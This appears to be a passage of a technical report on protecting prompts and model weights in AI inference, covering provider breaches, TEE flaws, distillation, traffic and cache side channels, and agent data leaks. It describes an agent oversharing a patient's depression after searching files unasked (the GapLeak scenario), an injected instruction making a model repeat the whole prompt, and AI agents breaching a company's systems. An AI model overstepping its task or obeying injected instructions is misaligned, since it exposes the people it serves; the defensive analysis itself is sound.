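The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, in late October, a thief took all of the roughly 200 AWS keys that Moore had sent as bait to one provider during a few short periods. If the thief had been copying nine requests in ten at random, the chance of getting all 200 would have been less than one in a billion, so the thief was either copying everything or picking out requests that seemed to contain keys. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, and a hospital that used that provider in those periods should assume its notes were copied.

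Some of the stolen requests never reached a model, because the provider had already rejected them. Moore concludes that the thief was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation and nobody has confirmed the cause. If Moore is right, the theft probably happened before the provider applied any retention setting, so zero data retention (ZDR) could not have prevented it.

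In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. Moore said a privacy flag does not help when the attacker already has access.

The thieves tried some of the keys within hours. They searched the accounts for files and passwords, tried to create their own users so they could return, and tried to switch on AI models in Amazon's Bedrock service. One attacker used keys from two of the providers together, from a single rented server, so the three breaches were probably not three separate events.

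### Readers who didn't have to break in

Other people read prompts without having to break in. Sellers on one open marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and kept what customers sent. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

Customers didn't necessarily choose these sellers. Moore found that one router, a company that passes requests on to model providers, was quietly sending some of its traffic to the marketplace. The company has since told Dragos that it stopped. A hospital could have checked the router's privacy policy and still had its notes read by a stranger in another country.

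The most troubling results involve a Chinese AI lab that Moore doesn't name. Between July and October, the lab opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the markings evidently gave no protection. The lab also opened links from prompts sent to American companies that host its models.

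An automatic scanner could explain many of those visits, but a person posted one link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Moore sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the prompt.

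Novita, a company that hosts other developers' models, has confirmed that it forwarded some requests for models by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, to MiniMax's own official service, as reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). So when a customer picks a host to keep prompts away from a model's developer, the developer may receive them anyway. This doesn't show that MiniMax is the lab in Moore's study.

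### What the bait can't measure

An industry-wide breach rate can't be calculated from three breached providers. Moore tested widely used services, not a random sample. The two million prompts aren't separate tests, because one intrusion exposes every prompt that passes through while it lasts.

The method also misses any thief who doesn't touch the bait. Someone who steals clinical notes to blackmail patients has no reason to try an AWS key. Small thefts are hard to catch as well. Suppose a service received 1,000 baited prompts while a dishonest employee copied one prompt in 10,000. The chance that the employee took no bait at all is

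$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

so nine times out of ten the service would look clean.

Dragos sells security monitoring, so it benefits from alarming results. But the central finding doesn't depend on trusting Dragos, because one of the affected companies has confirmed that its intruder tested five of the planted keys.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to many outside providers. On November 22, the company announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also removed 125 endpoints, each roughly one model as served by one provider, from zero data retention (ZDR) eligibility.

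OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so fewer than 125 were proven violations. It hasn't named the three providers it dropped, and they may not be the three that Moore found breached. OpenRouter says the research showed no breach of its own systems.

OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to keep running such tests, and is checking network routes for hidden forwarding. Providers will have to give assurances before it restores their ZDR status. This is an improvement on the system before the study, when customers who selected ZDR were relying on promises from the companies on OpenRouter's list.

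### Together AI and the leaked samples

The company that confirmed the five planted keys is Together AI, which hosts models for other businesses. It had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July, and kept them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then included the repository's access key in public code.

Together's automated scanner detected the key and the company withdrew the code, but an intruder had already copied the key and downloaded the samples. The intruder searched the samples for login details and tested the ones they found. Faisal reports that Together was still checking whether the samples contained sensitive personal information, and that it believed the intruder's copies had since been deleted. The company had no practical way to confirm that no other copies existed.

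The July dates fit the earliest of Moore's three breaches, though they don't prove that Together was the provider. Nobody broke into the servers that ran the models. Together had authorised the collection of prompts, so the original weakness was the decision to keep them. The company has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and now checks every proposed code change for keys.

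### Fireworks AI

Attackers breached Fireworks AI, another hosting company, twice in October. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on October 6, when it found someone using its internal credentials. In the second, attackers went through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, reaching the machines on October 24 and running their own program on them, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks blames a criminal group that is after money.

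The attackers took billing records and, from some customers, login secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. A company that protects only its finished model leaves unfinished weights like these exposed.

Fireworks also held keys to its customers' own systems, which spread the damage. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, summarises the notices from two of them:

- Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An attacker logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials and read drivers' licence data, and Uber's alerts never went off.
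- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace.

In Uber's case, the login was valid and came from an authorized supplier. A system that checks every request will still approve requests made with such a login, unless it also limits where the supplier can connect from or how much the supplier can read.

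#### The retention promise to Notion

Notion, which makes workplace software, had customers' conversations with its AI assistant stolen. It had used Fireworks to classify these conversations for a feature called Insights. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected. Most of the stolen conversations had no label identifying who wrote them, but this gives limited protection because people often name themselves, their colleagues or their clients in the text.

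Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep this data. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion as saying it learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Notion evidently could not see this retention from outside.

On November 9, the day Notion wrote to affected customers, Fireworks stated in an updated notice that its inference service kept no data by default and that there was no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. The two accounts may be compatible if Fireworks meant live traffic and the attackers took the conversations from storage, but the harm to affected Notion users would be the same.

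Early notices were also too reassuring. On November 2 Fireworks told Notion about stolen data that turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that customer data might be involved, and it confirmed the full list on November 8, 15 days after the second intrusion. Notion had disconnected from Fireworks on November 3 and deleted its data there the next day. Those steps were sensible, but they couldn't affect the data the attackers already had.

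### NEAR AI: an intruder inside the TEE

NEAR AI sells inference in TEEs and publishes the code that runs in them. In November an intruder ran code on one of its inference servers. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that on November 8 the intruder could have watched users' requests on that server, including those in confidential mode.

Miller dates the attack to November 6 to 8 and traces it through two layers:

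1. NEAR's servers used SGLang, which has a control function for loading new weights into a running model. This function can turn the data it receives into running code, so it is supposed to require an administrator's password. NEAR never set one.
2. NEAR's own proxy, the program that receives outside requests, was supposed to keep strangers away from the control functions. A bug let one of the intruder's requests through.

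The memory encryption worked as designed throughout and kept out the host, but the intruder's code ran inside the encrypted environment, where the prompts are plaintext. Attestation wouldn't have detected the code either, because it arrived after startup.

The data the intruder is known to have taken came from less protected systems. The intruder moved from the inference server into other parts of NEAR AI's infrastructure and downloaded account details for about 100 users. They also reached 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't use TEEs, and retrieved chat histories and logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder opened stored conversations from its Private Chat product.

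A password would have blocked this route, at almost no cost.

### Phala: a TEE that wasn't in use

Phala sells only TEE-based inference. OpenRouter lists Phala's preliminary incident report among the notices it has received from providers. Miller links the breach to Moore's study and, based on a social media post, says Phala was apparently one of the three companies OpenRouter dropped.

According to Miller, whose account draws on a later, more detailed report from Phala, the intruder came through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Engineers generally use such modes to test software without all the security checks, and customers' prompts should never pass through a server in that state. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic.

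Two layers failed here as well. Perimeter controls failed at the dashboard, and the TEE was not used properly. If it had been, the intruder should still have found only ciphertext.

Attestation exists partly to catch this mistake, but customers who reach Phala through a gateway depend on the gateway to verify the attestation. One such gateway, OpenRouter, had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which was most of Phala's business.

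### Reviews that missed the flaws

Because these companies publish their code, outsiders can look for weaknesses before an attacker does. A reviewer compares the measurements in the attestations with the public code, then looks for anything the host could change without changing the attestation.

teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR software image since July. In August it noted that the SGLang control functions had no password. In September it noted that only the proxy stood between them and the internet. It didn't notice that one of the functions could run code, or that the proxy had a bug. In teemoon's own words, its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain". NEAR could have acted on the warning anyway, since nobody needs a complete attack in hand to set a password.

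More reviewers missed a flaw in the encryption sold by Venice, a company that resells private inference. Venice's format puts the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request. Someone who controls the server could therefore swap in their own key, read the hospital's summary, then encrypt it again with the hospital's key and send it on without the hospital noticing.

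KTibow, the security researcher who reported the flaw, claims it is worse than this because Venice or Phala could also insert an instruction telling the model to repeat everything before it, and the answer would then contain the notes themselves. Miller describes the flaw as something an insider or intruder could exploit and gives no example of anyone doing so.

Four volunteer reviews since March had examined the same code and missed the problem. One was Miller's own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who had built a program to encrypt traffic to Venice. They probably missed it because reviewers concentrate on proving which program is running. Here the right program was running as designed, but it used a key that nothing showed to be trustworthy.

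Professional audits are scarce. In 2025 the security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, the software underlying NEAR, Phala and therefore Venice's encryption. Miller knows of no other professional audit of these systems, and of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding flaws in them. A hospital that reads "open source and verifiable" on a provider's website should ask who has verified the system and which parts they checked.

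### Two October cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading laboratories had incidents of their own in October, neither of which involved the machines that run their models.

Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached internal messages and salary records. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic said the agents got no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking its bug bounty rules, but Cathedral maintained it had followed research standards.

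The outcome is consistent with good separation between Anthropic's office software and its models. It is weak evidence about whether the traffic limits and two-person approvals that guard the weights work, unless the agents tried to get past them. An attacker could also use contact details to send a hospital's staff a convincing fake message from Anthropic.

Prosecutors accuse an engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer was arrested on October 9 and has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

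### Would redesigned computation have helped?

The table sorts the cases by cause. Here, "verified TEE" means a TEE that the customer's own software checks before encrypting a prompt for it.

| Case | How the secret got out, or could have | Would a verified TEE have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's largest breach | Thief probably copied requests on arrival | Yes, if only the TEE could decrypt them |
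| Marketplace sellers | Companies on the route could read prompts | Yes, for the same reason |
| Unnamed Chinese lab | The lab kept prompts | Only if the lab agreed to run an inspected program |
| Together AI | Stored samples and a published key | Only if the program couldn't export samples |
| Fireworks AI | Stolen credentials and a breached supplier | For some prompts, but not for customers' keys or billing records |
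| Phala | Breached dashboard and a bypassed TEE | Yes |
| NEAR AI | Missing password and a proxy bug | No, the intruder was inside it |
| Venice | Reply key outside the encryption | No, the message format was at fault |
| Anthropic | Another company's business software | No |
| OpenAI | Alleged recording device | No |

The clearest benefit of encrypting prompts is protection from the companies between the customer and the model. A marketplace seller can log the ciphertext indefinitely without learning a diagnosis mentioned in the prompt. This protection disappears if a router decrypts the prompt to decide where to send it.

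Stored copies are a harder case because Together collected its samples on purpose, and a company can write a TEE program that does the same. With a TEE, though, the customer or their auditor could find the sampling function in the code and refuse to use the service. Notion's contract forbade retention, but Notion had no way to check compliance.

Homomorphic encryption would have given better protection than a TEE at NEAR. The intruder could have run any code on the server and still found only encrypted notes, because the key would have stayed with the hospital. MPC would have helped if the intruder had taken over only one machine. But if all the machines ran the same SGLang version with the same missing password, the intruder could have taken over the others in the same way and added up the shares to recover the notes. Neither method is fast enough to have been practical for NEAR.

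The licence data of Uber's drivers was in an ordinary cloud environment to which Fireworks had a key. Better control of that key was the only relevant defence, and no form of redesigned computation would have protected the data.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Two TEE services suffered breaches in one month, but this does not show that such services are unusually unsafe. Miller notes that TEE providers are overrepresented among those OpenRouter dropped, given that they carry 0.5% or less of its traffic. But traffic share is a poor guide to how many breaches to expect, because a company with little traffic can be as easy to break into as a large one.

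The share of providers is a better comparison than the share of tokens. Suppose five of a gateway's 60 providers used TEEs and all 60 were equally likely to fail. The chance that three failures would include at least one TEE provider is

$$1 - \frac{55}{60} \times \frac{54}{59} \times \frac{53}{58} \approx 0.23$$

Luck alone would produce this outcome 23% of the time, so the outcome is poor evidence that TEEs make a service less safe. The sample also can't show that they make a service safer.

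The cases aren't independent, either. NEAR, Phala and Venice all use dstack, and NEAR designed Venice's flawed message format. The public record is also skewed, because companies that publish their code attract people who look for flaws in it, while a provider with closed code and poor logs may never find out that it has lost anything. OpenRouter says some of the affected providers haven't posted a public notice.

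None of the known intruders put an interposer in a server or forged an attestation, which isn't surprising because they had easier ways in. But the record would look the same if a careful thief had used a stolen attestation key.

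## What leaks through normal use under either approach?

An AI service has to send answers to its customers, and those answers can reveal things its owner wanted to keep secret. An outsider may also learn something from the size of the messages or how quickly they arrive. Running the model in a TEE doesn't prevent these leaks, because it sends the same answers.

Operators commonly use four defences. Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can make. Padding adds meaningless data or delays to disguise a message's size or timing. Separate caches stop one customer's request from reusing another's KV cache. Output checks examine what the model is about to send and block some of it.

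| Leak | Rate limits | Padding | Separate caches | Output checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers | A little | No | No | A little |
| Guessing a topic from encrypted traffic | No | Partly | No | No |
| Guessing text from a shared cache | Partly | Partly, as delays | Yes | No |
| Extracting memorised training data | A little | No | No | Partly |
| Agents' searches and web forms | No | No | No | Partly |

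### Copying a model through its answers

In 2024, researchers recovered some of a commercial model's actual weights by sending it ordinary requests. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, by a weight matrix $W$ to give every token in its vocabulary a score, $z = Wh$. There may be 50,000 scores, but they all come from only $d$ numbers, so they follow a pattern. If $d$ were 1, the scores for every prompt would be multiples of the same list, such as (2, 4, 6) and (5, 10, 15). With a larger $d$, an attacker collects more than $d$ lists, works out how many are independent, and from them reconstructs the matrix. Some ambiguity remains, because for any invertible matrix $G$

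$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

and the scores are the same whether the model uses $W$ or $WG$.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer. A service can make the attack harder by withholding the scores or adding noise to them, but this inconveniences developers who use them to judge how confident a model is.

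Distillation is a bigger commercial threat. A rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The new model may have much of what made the original valuable, even though the rival never gets the original weights.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

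According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the complaint about how the companies got the data. Anthropic said in February that Chinese labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. American developers also build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, but the parallel is weak because the Chinese developers released those models openly.

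It is harder to determine how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The documents are good evidence that distillation happens, but settling this disagreement would require comparing similar models trained with and without the American models' output. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the official and company disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI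 sector either.

The limits on outgoing traffic that protect the weights do little to stop leaks through normal use. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it reported. If each answer had 1,000 tokens of four bytes, the answers would total 64 gigabytes, about 4% of the size of Kimi K3, and would all leave through the channel reserved for answers.

Per-account rate limits don't help much either. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 667 per account, or 22 a day if all were made in one month, which is fewer than many honest programmers make. CyberScoop reports that the companies named in September also spread their requests across accounts and platforms. A provider can look for accounts that behave alike, check customers' identities more strictly or hide the model's detailed reasoning, but each measure also affects honest customers.

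Redesigned computation can make copying harder to detect. If the AI company can't read the answers, a program inside the TEE has to look for suspicious patterns instead. With homomorphic encryption, the company could count requests but couldn't check the answers at all.

### Topics in encrypted traffic

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. The encryption on an ordinary web connection hides the text but adds only a constant amount to its length:

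$$\text{size of ciphertext} = \text{size of plaintext} + C$$

If the answer contains "chronic kidney disease", with a space before each word, the three pieces are 8, 7 and 8 characters long. If $C$ is 20, someone watching the connection sees sizes of 28, 27 and 28. Many phrases fit those three numbers, but far fewer topics fit the sizes and timing of a whole answer.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals a conversation's topic, using 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. For 17 of the models, the best program scored at least about 98% on a measure of how well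 it found these conversations without raising false alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, the program would still find 5 to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. That projection is shaky because the test used fewer than 12,000 background questions, too few to measure very low false-alarm rates. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would matter: if the program caught 10% of the target conversations, half its alarms would be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about these figures.

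They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which benefited less from them than some other models:

| Fix | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Decoy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and xAI adopted fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably reduced the risk below a practical level for the attacks known at the time.

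In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. Their attack uses a language model to write text that fits the observed traffic, guided by examples the attacker has collected from the same application. On medical and legal conversations, it recovered about 70% of the information on average. The attacker has to prepare for each application separately, but an employee who uses the same service as the targeted colleague could do that.

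In a more recent study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. But they ran the models on their own server, so their results reveal little about whether the fixes work and don't show how well commercial services now protect their traffic.

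This leak is a greater risk to a person asking about their own symptoms than to our hospital. The person's internet provider knows whose connection it is, while someone watching the hospital's traffic might learn that a note concerned kidney disease without learning which patient had it. The hospital can also avoid most of the problem by turning off streaming, so that a 300-token summary appears all at once after about six seconds. That summary is about 1.2 kilobytes, so padding every summary to four kilobytes would hide its length too and use almost no extra bandwidth.

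Homomorphic encryption would also hide the lengths of individual words, because its ciphertexts are all the same size. An observer could still count the tokens if the hospital had to exchange a message with the server for each one.

### Text in a shared cache

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether the faster replies from a shared KV cache expose other customers' prompts on commercial services. A victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another account sent a prompt whose first 95% matched the victim's and measured the time to the first token of the reply. The researchers compared 250 such times with 250 for entirely new prompts.

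Researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At six of those seven, response times measured from the customer's side distinguished cached from new prompts with an average precision of 71 to 90%. Average precision was 100% at the seventh, which reported its own processing times. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

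Separate caches for each customer did become common, but customers who connected through a gateway could still end up sharing one. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between customers who connected directly. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway, all three providers showed some sharing, although for OpenAI it affected only 4.8% of requests. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one customer.

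The problem remained the following summer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 28 popular models on OpenRouter and found caches shared between accounts on 12 of them, one route that kept customers' caches separate, and no clear result for the rest. They could use the providers' own reports of how many tokens came from the cache instead of measuring response times. On one route they recovered eight secret words in a row, choosing each from four possibilities. That is only 16 bits, and a real attacker would have to guess from a much longer list.

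A customer can restore the separation by giving the gateway their own key for the provider, though they may lose the gateway's pricing. A gateway can't always separate its customers by opening more accounts. Anthropic, for example, allows 100 separate workspaces per organisation, and a gateway may have far more customers. Sun and colleagues propose sharing the cache only for public text at the start of a prompt, such as an application's standard instructions, and keeping a separate cache for each customer after that. In their model, this raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5%.

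Complete separation can cause longer delays. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that it raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion weights. Their alternative keeps the shared cache but delays replies when someone tries too many different continuations of the same text, so that cached text looks uncached. This made three known attacks little better than guessing.

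Delays still let the first few guesses through, which could be enough against hospital notes that follow a known template. They also don't help if the reply includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. The hospital should insist on a separate cache, and it would lose little because its notes could still share their cached template.

### Memorised training data

When a model repeats a passage it memorised from the hospital's records, the passage reaches the user in a normal response, which neither an access check nor a TEE is designed to block.

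*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested how well commercial models resist this by trying to extract 14 books from four of them. It extracted text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without using any trick to get around their safeguards. It got the most text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it used different settings for each model, so this doesn't establish that Claude memorised more than the others. The amounts extracted are also a minimum for what each model memorised, because the method may have missed some text.

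Books are easier to extract than most patient records because a popular book, or long quotations from it, may occur many times in the training data, while a clinical note usually occurs once. Still, hospital notes contain a lot of copied text, and a paragraph that doctors paste into a patient's file at every visit could occur dozens of times. Removing duplicates before training reduces this risk and has little downside.

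An output check can compare each answer with the training records and block long matches. It will miss paraphrases and translations, and the operator has to keep a searchable version of the records, which could also be stolen. Rate limits slow the extraction of a whole book but do little to protect a one-page note. Differential privacy also helps, but it reduces quality, as described earlier. The simplest precaution is to let only the hospital's own staff use the adapted model.

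### Searches and tools

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or filling in a form. Every web search sends some information to a company outside the protected environment. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes how a research agent breaks a question into several smaller searches and often sends them to an outside search service, even if the model runs entirely on the user's own computer.

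Suppose a doctor asks an agent to check whether a patient's treatment is safe. The agent searches for a rare disease, then two drugs, then advice on taking them during pregnancy. None of the searches contains the patient's name, but together they describe someone a local reader might recognise. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies how websites can infer private information from what an agent searches for and opens, including interests that emerge over several visits. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the website is the intended recipient.

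Agents can also disclose far more than the task requires. *GapLeak* (2026) describes a three-stage attack, which might work like this at a hospital:

1. An agent is filling in a referral form, and a required insurance number is missing. Instead of asking the doctor, it searches the patient's files and emails.
2. By the time it finds the number, it has also read notes about the patient's depression, which stay in its working context.
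3. The website has an optional box and suggests that more background will speed up the referral. The agent adds the depression.

An operator can reduce these leaks by limiting which sites an agent may contact and checking each outgoing message. A check can remove names and insurance numbers fairly reliably, but if it also removes the name of the rare disease, the search becomes useless. The operator can also keep a copy of a drug database inside the TEE. The agent can then look up interactions without sending a query outside, but the operator has to store and regularly update the copy, and the agent loses access to the wider web. When information is missing, the safest rule is to make the agent ask the doctor, though this takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

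Even an agent that contacts only the AI service leaves a pattern in its traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded encrypted traffic from teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning, and identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy. Agents call the model repeatedly and pause while they use tools, so turning off streaming would probably hide less for them than it does for a single summary.

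A hospital that checks a TEE's attestation should therefore also check which outside addresses the program can reach. With homomorphic encryption, the server can't read a search query the model writes, so the hospital would have to decrypt the query and send it out itself. The hospital could then inspect every query before sending it, but the search company would still see the ones the hospital sent.

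## What does each approach demand of the people who run it?

Perimeter controls need constant attention because accounts, rules and alerts change every week. A TEE needs attention mainly when the software or hardware changes. A company that adopts TEEs also has to maintain most of its perimeter controls, since somebody still has an account that can approve a new program or edit the key policy. The table covers one year of our hospital's summarising service.

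| Task | Perimeter controls | Extra work with a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Set up accounts, network rules and alerts | Make the build repeatable, arrange an audit, run services that check attestations and release keys |
| Software update | Review and install it | Approve the new measurement, withdraw the old one |
| Key rotation | Encrypt the weights key again | Run any re-encryption of the weights inside a TEE |
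| Fault-finding | Log in and inspect the live server | Reproduce the fault on another machine |
| Breach response | Close accounts, change keys, examine servers | Withdraw flawed versions and suspect chips, with less evidence to examine |
| Staff departure | Close the person's accounts | Replace their right to sign or approve programs |
| New hardware | Apply the existing rules | Find a chip with TEE support and approve its measurements |

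### Permissions, alerts and exceptions

Permissions accumulate because people change projects and nobody complains about having too much access. Suppose the AI company has 400 employees with 30 permissions each and 600 programs with ten each. Checking all 18,000 permissions for 20 seconds each takes 100 hours, or 400 hours a year with four reviews. A manager with 20 seconds per item will probably approve nearly everything. It works better to remove any permission that nobody has used for 90 days and review only the rest. Emergency accounts are the exception, because people rarely use them and they are often the most powerful.

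Reviewing alerts takes more time. If the service records ten million events a day and its rules wrongly flag one in 100,000, the security team gets 100 false alarms a day, which take 25 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Rules that flag a tenth as many events would cut this to two and a half hours, but a careful intruder would also be more likely to go unnoticed. Companies increasingly use AI to do the first sorting of alerts. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) mentions using the company's Gemini models to speed up the analysis of possible attacks.

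Temporary exceptions to the rules are easy to forget. An engineer might open a network route for a supplier's test and leave it open afterward. If the company grants two exceptions a week and closes only half of them, 52 are still open after a year and 156 after three. If every exception expires after 13 weeks, no more than 26 are open at once unless someone renews them.

Strict controls also slow down researchers. If 50 researchers each request access to the weights three times a week and wait 20 minutes for a second person's approval, they wait 50 hours a week in total. They can do other work in the meantime, so the company loses less than 50 hours of work. But the delay gives them a reason to ask for longer-lasting permissions or keep a copy of the model somewhere less protected, and either would undermine the controls.

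Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* argues that TEEs can simplify some of this. (Asad and Grunseid work for the same company.) In an ordinary system, one team may write network rules, another the rules for keys, and a third may record who fetched which key. With attestation, a key server can decide based on which program is requesting a key, so one policy can do all three jobs. This is plausible for releasing keys, but a company using this approach still has to limit where the program can send data and watch who edits the policy.

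### Who can check the program?

An attestation gives the hospital a measurement, but the hospital needs to know which source code produced it. Compiling the same code twice often gives two different files, and therefore two different measurements. The build process may record the time, for example, or download a newer version of a library.

A reproducible build produces identical output from the same code, whoever compiles it. The developers fix the exact version of every tool and library, usually by listing its hash, and remove dates and other details that vary between machines. Anyone can then compile the published code and compare the result with the company's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a build often has three steps: compiling the program, packaging it with the files it needs, and turning the package into an image the TEE can load. All three have to be reproducible, because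 a date added in the last step would be enough to make the results differ.

Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that full reproducibility is "not the status quo". A common alternative is to have an outside service such as GitHub Actions build the program and sign a statement about which code it used. This is easier, but the hospital then has to trust that service too. An expert can also compare the compiled program with the source code, but this is slow.

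Repeating the build protects against an attacker who has taken over the company's build machine and inserts malicious code into each release. It doesn't help if everyone who repeats the build uses the same corrupted tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that the build process for SGX programs downloaded some of its tools over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them.

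A successful comparison shows that the company is running the published code. Someone still has to read that code, and few hospitals employ anyone who can. NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute took ten consultants 100 person-days, including 15 on the public report. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report that they examined the design and selected components, but not the AMD-based platform that runs the TEEs. They found strong protection against a rogue employee, but also found that Google as a whole could still expose users' data by having its central systems authorise a modified server.

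If consultants cost $2,000 a day, a review of that size would cost $200,000. A small company can't pay for one with every release, and even Google frequently updates the software that its review covered. Auditing the whole system once and then examining each change is more realistic. Google publishes a hash of every program before using it, but reviewers can only tell from the hash that there is a new version, not what changed, so they need access to the code.

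Reviewers also have to check settings. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system and emphasised gaps in what the measurements covered. An environment variable (a setting the program reads when it starts) could change how the program handled data without changing its measurement. Confidential AI's system releases keys to a program only if its startup options match the approved ones. This closes the gap for those options, but engineers need a new approval to change even a harmless one.

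### Updating and withdrawing versions

With an ordinary server, an engineer reviews an update, installs it and restarts the server. With a TEE, the update goes through more steps:

1. The company builds the new version, and someone else repeats the build.
2. The company publishes the measurement and adds it to the KMS's approved list.
3. It starts new servers, tests them and moves customers over.
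4. It shuts down the old servers and removes their measurement from the list.

The last step, removing the old measurement, has to be timed correctly. If the company does it while old servers are still running, a server that crashes can't get the weights key when it restarts. If the company forgets to do it, an attacker can start the old version and exploit its flaws to get the weights. Forgetting is the more likely mistake because nothing stops working. The company could guard against it by giving every approval an expiry date. Forgetting to renew an approval would then cause an outage but wouldn't expose the weights.

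Withdrawing versions also makes it harder to undo a bad update. Engineers normally return to the previous version when a new one has problems. But if the update fixed a security flaw, attackers could exploit the previous version, so engineers have to repair the new one while customers wait.

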